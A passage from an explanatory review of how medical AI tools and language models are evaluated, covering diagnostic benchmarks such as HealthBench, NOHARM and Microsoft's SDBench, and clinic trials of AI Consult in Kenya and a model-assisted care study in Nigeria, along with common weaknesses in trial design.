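| Later illness | New strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths after a stroke (26% lower rate) | Breast cancers between screenings (1.55 v 1.76 per 1,000); bowel cancer |
| Survival | Hospital patients in Taiwan (3.6% v 4.3% died) | Deaths from breast or bowel cancer |

The favourable results for illness and survival each come from a single trial, while those for detection come from dozens. The value of a detection result depends on how good the evidence is that finding the condition earlier improves health. Older trials showed that mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer, so finding more small invasive cancers probably helps some women, though nobody has yet measured how much. There is also good evidence that reopening a blocked heart artery sooner saves heart muscle and lives. The evidence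 is less complete for screening people for a weak heart before they have symptoms. Effective drugs exist, but Ong and colleagues point out that trials have yet to establish whether finding the condition earlier with an AI-read ECG leads to earlier treatment and better health.

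## Testing language models on exams and written cases

Most of the tools in those trials answer one fixed question, such as whether a heart is pumping weakly, but people can ask a language model anything. A single reply may give the correct diagnosis and recommend a sensible blood test but make a dangerous omission, so researchers can't simply mark it right or wrong.

A chatbot's reply also depends on how the question is worded. A man who types "tight chest on the stairs, probably just unfit" may get different advice than a doctor who types "exertional chest pain, smoker, 58", even if both are describing the same patient. Most chatbots also generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different replies.

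Many medical questions have no single reference standard. A biopsy can show whether a lump was cancer, but good doctors disagree about whether to scan a painful back now or wait six weeks. Models also change quickly, and companies have often replaced the one tested by the time researchers publish a trial.

### Exam questions and published cases

The oldest tests use exam questions. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams, and Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on it in 2023. On PubMedQA, which consists of yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, a combination of models called CURE scored 95.0%. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which cites both scores, argues that accuracy on such questions is a poor guide to safety.

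One reason is that whoever writes an exam question does much of the doctor's work by providing the examination results, picking out the relevant findings and listing the right answer among the options. If an urgent scan is one of the options, the question can't test whether the model would have suggested it without being given the option.

Published case reports are harder than multiple-choice exams because they offer no answers to choose from. Researchers usually give the model the whole case and ask what is wrong with the patient. But the doctor who wrote the report knew the diagnosis and chose the details accordingly. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues in which models were better at naming the final diagnosis than at the earlier step of listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Doctors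 use this list, called the differential diagnosis, to decide what to test for.

Both kinds of test are prone to contamination, which means that a model's training data may have included the test questions and their answers. Exam questions and famous cases appear in books and on websites. If a model has memorised 30% of the questions and can work out 70% of the others, it will score 79%. Researchers can limit contamination by using cases published after the model's training ended, but those cases soon become training data for the next model.

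### Conversations graded against a checklist

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer to how people use chatbots. It has 5,000 health conversations and was developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). For each conversation, physicians listed what a good reply should contain and avoid. A second language model checks the reply against this list, adding points for good features and subtracting points for harmful ones.

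OpenAI has published scores for several of its older models, as percentages:

| Model and release date | All conversations | Hard subset | Points that physicians agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1, December 2024 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3, April 2025 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 57.6 | 30.0 | 90.0 |

Models improved quickly, but the choice of subset affects the score as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o looks nearly perfect in the last column and very poor in the one before it, and a company could truthfully advertise either figure.

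Average scores can also obscure the bad replies that some patients would get. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance was about a third lower than average, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

A newer version, *HealthBench Professional*, uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work: advice about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Its scoring deducts points for long replies, because a model can satisfy more of a checklist by including everything that might be relevant, but a busy doctor would then have trouble finding the important advice.

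Researchers use models as graders because no team of doctors could mark so many replies every time a company releases a model. However, *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study by Nasser in which each grader was consistent by its own standards but the graders barely agreed with each other on absolute scores. Their agreement was 0.042, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 70 from one grader therefore can't be compared with a score of 70 from another.

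*No-Harm-Jury* instead uses a panel of models, which together produced 35 scores for each of 2,849 replies. Using a panel reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but it can't remove mistakes that the models share. Models can share quite a few mistakes, as shown by the seven systems that failed the same 11 orthopaedic cases.

### Counting harm instead of accuracy

The NOHARM benchmark measures how much harm could result from following a model's advice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes its 1,100 tasks, which are based on questions that primary care doctors send to specialists in ten fields. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, an average of three times each. The researchers then tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that look up medical sources before answering.

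The worst system's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. Multiple-choice exams can detect almost none of these errors. Readers also find omissions hard to notice, because everything the reply does include may be correct.

The 24.6% figure assumes that a doctor does exactly what the system recommends and nothing else. Most doctors would add some of the missing steps themselves, so the figure is not an injury rate. It is also hard to compare with other estimates. For example, *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot replies to real patients' questions unsafe, but that study used different questions and a different definition of a bad answer.

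Benchmarks can rank the same kinds of product in opposite orders. On NOHARM, specialised clinical tools did better than general-purpose models. But researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two popular clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* notes that general models' training data include medical exams, and that OpenAI created HealthBench, which the comparison used. The difference may also be real, since looking up a guideline probably helps more with a specialist's question than with an exam. Hospitals choosing a product would do better to rely on a test that resembles their own use of it than to look for an overall winner.

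### Microsoft's simulated consultations

Most written tests give the model all the facts at once. Microsoft tried to remove this advantage with a benchmark called SDBench and a system called MAI-DxO. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described the first results, and *Science* published a peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026.

The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient, such as a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around her tonsils. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that isn't in the published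 case, the gatekeeper generates a plausible made-up result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.

MAI-DxO has one language model play the roles of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks the others' work. Together they decide what to do next.

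For the 2025 version, 21 generalist doctors from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked on the 56 most recent cases. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because the answers were online. They were right 19.9% of the time, and the best doctor reached 41%. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO, which used OpenAI's o3 model, scored 85.5% on all 304 cases.

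In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that doctors normally have textbooks and colleagues to consult, and that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions. The objection about resources was a good one, because doctors in the *Science* version scored 36% with textbooks and online references, compared with 22% without them (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). MAI-DxO scored 83%, so most of the gap remained even when doctors had these resources. Nobody tested specialists or teams of doctors, who would normally handle such patients.

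Contamination probably doesn't explain the result. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases hidden while they developed the system, and most of these cases appeared after the models' training ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. The grading was also reasonably reliable. A language model judged whether each diagnosis was close enough to the correct one to lead to essentially the same treatment, and it disagreed with physicians on 5 of 112 diagnoses. In four of those, the physicians thought it was too strict.

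Much of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. The *Science* study tested several with and without Microsoft's panel, and Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian article, *Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors' diagnoses in complex cases*, gives these figures for the journal cases:

| Model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
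| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 72% | almost 87% |

Used alone, GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-5, but it did better as part of the panel. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model update will improve its system, and has to test the whole system again. The benchmark also included more typical emergency department cases. MAI-DxO scored 80% on these and doctors scored 47%, but the panel did little better than GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 alone.

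The panel's clearest benefit was fewer tests. In the 2025 version, o3 alone ordered simulated tests and visits costing an average of $7,850 per case. The average was $2,397 for one version of MAI-DxO, which was slightly more accurate (79.9% against 78.6%), and $2,963 for the doctors. The researchers took test prices from an American health system and charged $300 for each visit. They stopped counting once a doctor or AI system gave a diagnosis, even a wrong one, although a real patient with the wrong diagnosis would often come back for more tests. This makes the doctors look cheaper than they would be in practice.

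### Why the simulation differs from a clinic

Every patient in the journal cases was ill, most with an unusual condition. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives. When a disease is rare, false positives can far outnumber true ones, as in the earlier screening example.

The gatekeeper also answers questions more reliably than a typical patient. Its answers are accurate and in clinical language, and no test result is late or ruined by a mislabelled sample. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO asked about it, the gatekeeper confirmed it, and MAI-DxO reached the diagnosis at a cost of $795, while o3 alone ordered a brain scan and got the answer wrong at a cost of $3,431. A real patient might have denied drinking the sanitiser or been too confused to answer.

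Costs in dollars also leave out pain, risk and delay. An invasive biopsy and a scan may cost the same, but patients would not see them as equal.

These results show that the best systems can reason through hard cases better than a generalist working alone. If the results hold with real patients, they would support using such a system for second opinions when doctors have been unable to diagnose an illness. Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO's assessments with physicians' at a Boston hospital. Google has already tried its own system in a primary care clinic (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026).

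### Doctors using a chatbot on written cases

The best-known trials of doctors with a chatbot used GPT-4 and are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. Graders gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the next steps and the final answer. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while doctors using it scored 76%. Part of this gap may reflect skill in writing prompts, because the researchers had written a careful prompt for GPT-4 and the doctors had no training in how to use it.

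A second trial had a better result. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 doctors on deciding what to do for patients in a set of cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, but took about two minutes longer per case. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. Management decisions have several defensible answers and require doctors to remember many things, so a chatbot's list of considerations may help more with management than with diagnosis.

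Newer models are much stronger. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, matched or outperformed both doctors and GPT-4 in a series of experiments, some of which used the records of real emergency patients. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) suggests that o1 may be especially useful early on, when little information is available. These results and Rao's finding that models are poor at differential diagnosis can both hold, because Rao and colleagues scored models against an ideal answer, while the o1 study compared them with doctors, who also fall short of the ideal.

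Although models have improved, doctors using AI can still do worse than AI alone. *First, do NOHARM* also describes a randomised study of 101 American generalists. Those with AI help did better than those with conventional resources, but they scored lower than many of the AI systems alone and often left out valuable recommendations that the AI had made.

### Members of the public

People without medical training have a harder task, because they must decide which symptoms to mention and then judge the reply. A team led from the University of Oxford tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). They gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out, and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever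 they would normally use at home.

| | Models given the full scenario | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the comparison group. Transcripts showed that many users left out important details, and that the models often mentioned a relevant condition that the user then left out of the final answer. Two people described a similar headache, a sign of bleeding around the brain, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

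The study tested models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But higher benchmark scores alone can't show that newer models have fixed the problem, because a model can answer a prewritten question perfectly and still fail to get the facts from a worried person. Another limit is that the participants were acting out a script. Someone with a real headache can say whether it hurts to bend the neck, even if no script mentions it, and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients, and these simulated patients did better than the human participants, which is another reason for caution about Microsoft's gatekeeper.

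Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a newer OpenAI product that answers consumers' health questions, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The researchers wrote 60 cases, varied details such as the patient's sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms, and collected 960 replies. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of the replies to emergency cases, it recommended care that was not urgent enough. For example, in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, it was more likely to recommend less urgent care when a relative had played down the symptoms.

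OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect how people normally use the service, and that it keeps updating the model. A more detailed reply, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (2026), attributed the triage failures to the requirement to choose one of four lettered options without asking any questions. Its researchers tested five general-purpose models on 17 scenarios. Accuracy was about six percentage points higher when the messages resembled those of real patients. In an asthma case, some models advised emergency care when answering in their own words but picked a less urgent option when forced to choose a letter.

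This is a strong objection to treating 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health fails real users. It doesn't show that the product is safe, because the reply tested other models on fewer cases. Free text may also make the test too easy. A researcher can mark a long answer correct if it says "go to the emergency department" anywhere, but the Oxford participants often failed to act on good advice on their screens.

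## Testing language models in working clinics

Written cases leave out much of what makes a real consultation difficult, such as a crying child, a queue outside, or a clinician with no time to read advice on a screen. AI Consult, which comments on clinicians' notes at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, probably has the best evidence of any language model under such conditions. Two large studies, in 2025 and 2026, tested nearly identical versions of it.

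### How AI Consult raises its alerts

An earlier version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The version in both studies runs automatically, and only its red alerts interrupt the clinician.

Penda set the boundaries between green, yellow and red by giving the model written definitions and examples. A record without vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, gets a red alert because many later decisions depend on them. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts, but this produced so many alerts that Penda relaxed the rule. When a clinician changes the record after an alert, the software checks it again, so Penda can count the visits that end with a red alert unresolved.

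Korom and colleagues report that in the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended in red both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, for whom the software ran silently. Clinicians with the tool were often missing the alerts or not acting on them. Penda made the software faster, coached these clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending in red then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

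### The 2025 study

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The error rates come from a random sample of 5,666 of the study's nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
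| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (could be chance) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (could be chance) | 13% |

The comparison group had no such coaching, so the second column shows the combined effect of the software and the coaching. Treatment errors were lower by about 7 per 100 visits with the tool. That implies a rate of about 57 per 100 without it, so raters still found a treatment error in about half of the records from the group that had it.

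Pairs of physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because the physicians didn't know which group a record came from, their disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference between the groups than to create a false one.

A more serious concern is that the physicians who rated the care saw only the notes. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it, and a fuller note can earn a better rating for the same care. Ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be because a language model had also helped to shape the notes. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians.

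The study provides little evidence about patients' health. Only 39% of patients answered the follow-up call, and whether they had sought care elsewhere was a poor measure of the quality of their care. Among patients who received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably went elsewhere because they hadn't been given a drug they wanted. A tool that prevents needless prescriptions could therefore score worse on this measure.

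### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The University of Birmingham, which helped run the trial, calls it one of the first to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and lost contact with fewer than 1% of them.

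The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a life-threatening event. A panel of Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted as failures.

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

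Before adjustment, the failure rate was slightly higher with AI. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with AI, with an odds ratio of 0.77. Because failures were rare, this means about a 23% lower risk. The uncertainty range is 0.55 to 1.08, or from 45% lower to 8% higher, so chance could explain the difference.

The likeliest reason for the reversal is that the two groups attended different clinics. The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and between officers, while the raw percentages don't. In the 2025 study, Penda had split the clinicians within each clinic. The trial apparently didn't, and its patients ended up very unevenly spread:

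| Clinic | Patients with AI Consult | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 1,088 | 401 |
| Kawangware | 329 | 24 |
| Umoja 1 | 310 | 723 |
| Pipeline | 90 | 585 |

If treatment fails more often at clinics where most patients were in the AI group, perhaps because people there are sicker, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. The same thing happened in the earlier invented example, where the treatment helped both severely and mildly ill patients but looked harmful overall because doctors gave it mostly to the severely ill.

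Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal or give the number of failures at each clinic, so this explanation is an inference. A few busy officers with unusually high failure rates could have had the same effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this is weaker evidence than 14 separate results would be. The statistical model based each clinic's estimate partly on results from the others, which pulls all the estimates towards the same average.

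The adjusted figure is still the better guide, because it compares patients at similar clinics. It means about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so 5 per 1,000 would mean 2,000 fewer failures. At the trial's average of 4 cents per patient, the model would cost about $16,000 a year. The trial didn't show that the tool helps patients, but it didn't rule out a benefit that would be well worth that cost.

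### Better notes and similar prescriptions

The panel also rated 2,000 records and preferred those written with AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Specific decisions about patients changed much less:

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever who were prescribed antibiotics | 110 of 145 (76%) | 135 of 170 (79%) |
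| Antimalarial prescriptions without a positive test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| New diagnoses of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Malnutrition diagnoses in children under five | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) |

Chance could explain all of these differences, though some groups are too small to reveal a moderate effect. After adjustment, antibiotic spending was 15 cents per patient lower with the tool, possibly because officers chose cheaper drugs.

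The changes may have been small partly because officers often didn't follow all of the advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Officers must have followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of those, so the panel probably often thought they should have done more. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

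The panel found no serious harm caused by the software. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went into hospital, which is too few to rule out a rare harm.

### A second examination in Nigeria

In both Kenyan studies, physicians judged the quality of care from the clinician's record alone. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) also used the judgement of doctors who had examined the same patients. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers with a three-year diploma saw each patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it.

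A doctor at the clinic examined the patient separately and provided all the treatment, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. The doctor later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The researchers also arranged laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia in patients with relevant symptoms.

The study covered 660 visits. In the early weeks, a software error always showed doctors the original plan first, so the analysis of their ratings uses only the 491 later visits.

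After reading the model's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They said after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. The doctors saw little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans missing a needed medicine fell from 38% to 36%, but tests the doctors considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

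Academic physicians who had not met the patients were more favourable. They reviewed the records of 59 patients, including the doctor's own notes and the test results. The table shows the approximate share of plans in which each group found an error:

| | Original plans | Revised plans |
|---|---|---|
| Academic reviewers | 63% | 48% |
| Doctors who had examined the patients | 93% | 90% |

The researchers chose these 59 because the doctors had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The percentages therefore don't represent patients in general, but both groups judged the same plans. Much of the disagreement seems to concern uncontrolled high blood pressure, for which the model often prompted changes. The academic reviewers valued these changes more than the doctors did. The reviewers may have been right, since they had more training and high blood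 pressure does damage over years. But the doctors may have known that the patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking tablets.

The laboratory results don't depend on either group's opinion. The model's advice led to 27 extra anaemia tests, of which one was positive. About 11% of the patients in that analysis had anaemia, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases. Of 15 extra tests for urinary tract infection, one was positive.

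The advice helped health workers avoid 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, but it also led one to remove a test that would have been positive. The model's advice was to confirm a positive result before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. The share of wrong treatment decisions for the three conditions hardly changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%.

The health workers had been trained to treat the advice as potentially flawed and adopt only what they agreed with, but they followed good and bad suggestions at nearly the same rate. The model made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it away. The doctor's plan is an imperfect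 standard, though, because the doctors also failed to order tests for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia.

### What the record leaves out

A model can improve a clinician's note even when it lacks information the clinician never collected. Suppose a health worker sees a two-year-old with a cough and doesn't count her breaths. From the note, the model suggests a more precise diagnosis, a follow-up date and some advice for her mother. These changes improve the note, so a reviewer who reads only the note will rate it higher. But nothing in the note shows the model or the reviewer that the girl is breathing 60 times a minute, a sign of pneumonia that a doctor in the room could see.

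Software can prompt clinicians for some missing information, as AI Consult does when a record has no vital signs. It can't easily detect a poor examination, because a note of "no rash" looks the same whether or not anyone lifted the child's shirt to check.

Abaluck and colleagues tested how much of the model's poor advice came from missing information. They replaced the health worker's account of symptoms and examination findings with the doctor's, left the care plan unchanged, and ran the model again. Per 100 patients, suggestions about laboratory tests that agreed with the doctor's plan rose from 37 to 47, and conflicting ones fell from 49 to 42. Suggestions about drugs hardly changed, and the model still made more than one conflicting suggestion per patient. Missing information therefore seems to explain only a small part of the poor advice. The doctors' notes may also have been incomplete,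 or the model may have drawn different conclusions from the same facts.

Researchers have a practical reason to keep rating notes. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that some outcomes are easy to attribute to a model, while others, such as deaths, matter more to patients but have many other causes. The Nigerian method is a useful compromise because a second examination can reveal mistakes that don't show in the first clinician's notes, without waiting for patients to be harmed.

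### Other explanations for the missing benefit

The Kenyan result may also reflect how few patients had a bad outcome. Only 196 had a treatment failure, and about 98% of patients avoided one even without AI. The trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, which is more than most tools could achieve. It also excluded people who needed emergency care, so if the tool mainly helps the occasional very sick patient, its benefit would be hard to detect.

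Two deaths in the 2025 study fit this explanation. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had raised red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician didn't have the tool. The software was running without showing its alerts, and had flagged the need for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Penda's reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable, although this is easier to judge once the outcome is known. In Nigeria, the share of plans that risked severe harm fell by about one percentage point, but that could be due to chance.

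Fourteen days is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating a long-term condition. The short follow-up is a less convincing explanation for the Kenyan result, because clinicians with the tool didn't diagnose high blood pressure or start treatment for it more often. Any later benefit would have to come from something other than treating more people for high blood pressure.

The comparison may also have understated the tool's effect. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement than at many other clinics. Officers in both groups worked in the same buildings and could learn from each other. One clinician in the 2025 study said that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". If so, the comparison group also improved, which would have reduced the measured difference.

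Both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, and newer models are much stronger. A better model would probably give fewer useless suggestions and might detect more gaps in a record. It would still depend on clinicians to examine the patient properly and act on the advice.

### Other studies with real patients

If clinicians' notes leave out too much, the model can question the patient directly. Google tried this with its experimental system AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, 98 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment, and their doctors received the transcript. AMIE's suggested diagnoses matched the confirmed one in more than half of cases.

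*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one under the preset safety rules, but corrected or added to as many as six. Even with no stops in 98 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could be as high as 3% or 4%. Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), emphasizes a benefit beyond diagnosis. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better than they would have with an ordinary appointment.

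Researchers have also begun randomised trials of other uses. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot for patients moving from primary care to a specialist. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, tested one that community members helped design. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, compared AMIE-assisted care with usual care for patients with complex heart conditions.

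Hospitals can struggle to keep staff using a tool. Shaked, a system built on several language models, suggests diagnoses and treatments for emergency patients at Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel. Its developers say it has cut the time to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes, according to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026). A pilot study, *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), found that the hospital could introduce Shaked safely, but that clinicians used it less and less over four weeks. Penda's clinicians also left many alerts unresolved in their first month with AI Consult. That changed only after engineers made the software faster and managers began coaching the clinicians.

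## Weaknesses in the design and reporting of trials

Random assignment makes the groups in a trial alike at the start, but researchers can still measure the wrong thing, recruit too few patients or leave a disappointing result unpublished. The 2026 Kenyan trial of AI Consult was better designed than most but did not settle whether the software helps patients. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, rates 16 at low risk of bias, 26 as raising some concerns and 12 at high risk.

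### Outcomes that stand in for health

Many trials use a process measure as the main endpoint because care changes sooner than health does. This overstates a tool's value if the change in care makes little difference to patients. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested a pop-up warning for 5,060 hospital patients who had a sudden loss of kidney function and were taking drugs that might make it worse. The warning was a simple automated alert, but trials of AI alerts face the same problem.

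| | With alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor stopped one of the drugs within 24 hours | 61.1% | 55.9% |
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 23.1% | 25.3% |

Chance could explain the second difference but not the first. If the researchers had measured only prescriptions, reviewers would have counted the trial as a success. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes an older trial of software that interprets heart-rate traces during labour. That trial found no improvement in outcomes for mothers or babies.

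Colonoscopy researchers defend their usual process measure, the adenoma detection rate, with evidence that it predicts cancer. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* cites an estimate that each extra percentage point in the rate goes with about 3% less bowel cancer between examinations. On that basis, software that raised detection from 25% to 30% would prevent about one in seven of these cancers. But this calculation assumes that the extra adenomas are as dangerous as the others. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a Taiwanese trial with 1,356 participants in which detection rose significantly only in one exploratory subgroup. The gain came mostly from very small adenomas and meant more frequent follow-up examinations.

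Short follow-up can hide the benefit of treating a long-term condition. It can also exaggerate the benefit of screening, because some cases in the comparison group haven't been diagnosed yet. In a trial that lasts a few weeks, the tool is still new to clinicians, and their use of it may later rise or fall.

### Clinicians who know their group

In a drug trial, a dummy pill can keep doctors and patients from knowing who gets the treatment. This blinding is harder in trials of AI tools because clinicians can usually see whether software is advising them. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025) examined studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, that used AI either as the treatment or as a research method. Of 357 completed trials, 214 (60%) had no blinding.

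Doctors who know their new software is being tested may examine patients more carefully than usual, which makes the software look better, while doctors without it may try harder to keep up, which makes it look worse. The distortion is more serious when the same doctors also judge the outcome, such as who has sepsis. Researchers can prevent biased judgments by counting deaths or by using assessors who don't know which group each patient was in. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the patients, the interviewers who phoned them and the doctors who judged treatment failures didn't know who had AI Consult.

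### Learning that spreads between groups

Clinicians who use a tool may pass on what they learn to colleagues without it. Suppose clinicians make errors in 20% of visits and a tool cuts this to 10%. If their colleagues pick up three-tenths of the improvement, they will make errors in 17% of visits, and the trial will show a difference of 7 percentage points instead of 10.

The Kenyan officers shared clinics, some patients saw more than one officer, and a software fault briefly gave some of the comparison group access to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues left 254 patients out of the main analysis because breaches of the protocol might have put them in the wrong group. Removing patients after random assignment can unbalance the groups, but the numbers removed were small and almost equal (130 with AI and 124 without).

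Wilson and colleagues ran a higher risk of leakage because they randomised individual patients, so the same doctor could get alerts for some patients and not for others. They found no sign that the alert's effect shrank as the trial went on or as doctors saw more alerts, but such checks can miss a modest leak. *Multilevel Intervention Stepped Wedge Designs (MLI-SWDs)* advises assigning whole groups when leakage is likely to be serious, although this requires more patients.

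### How many patients a trial needs

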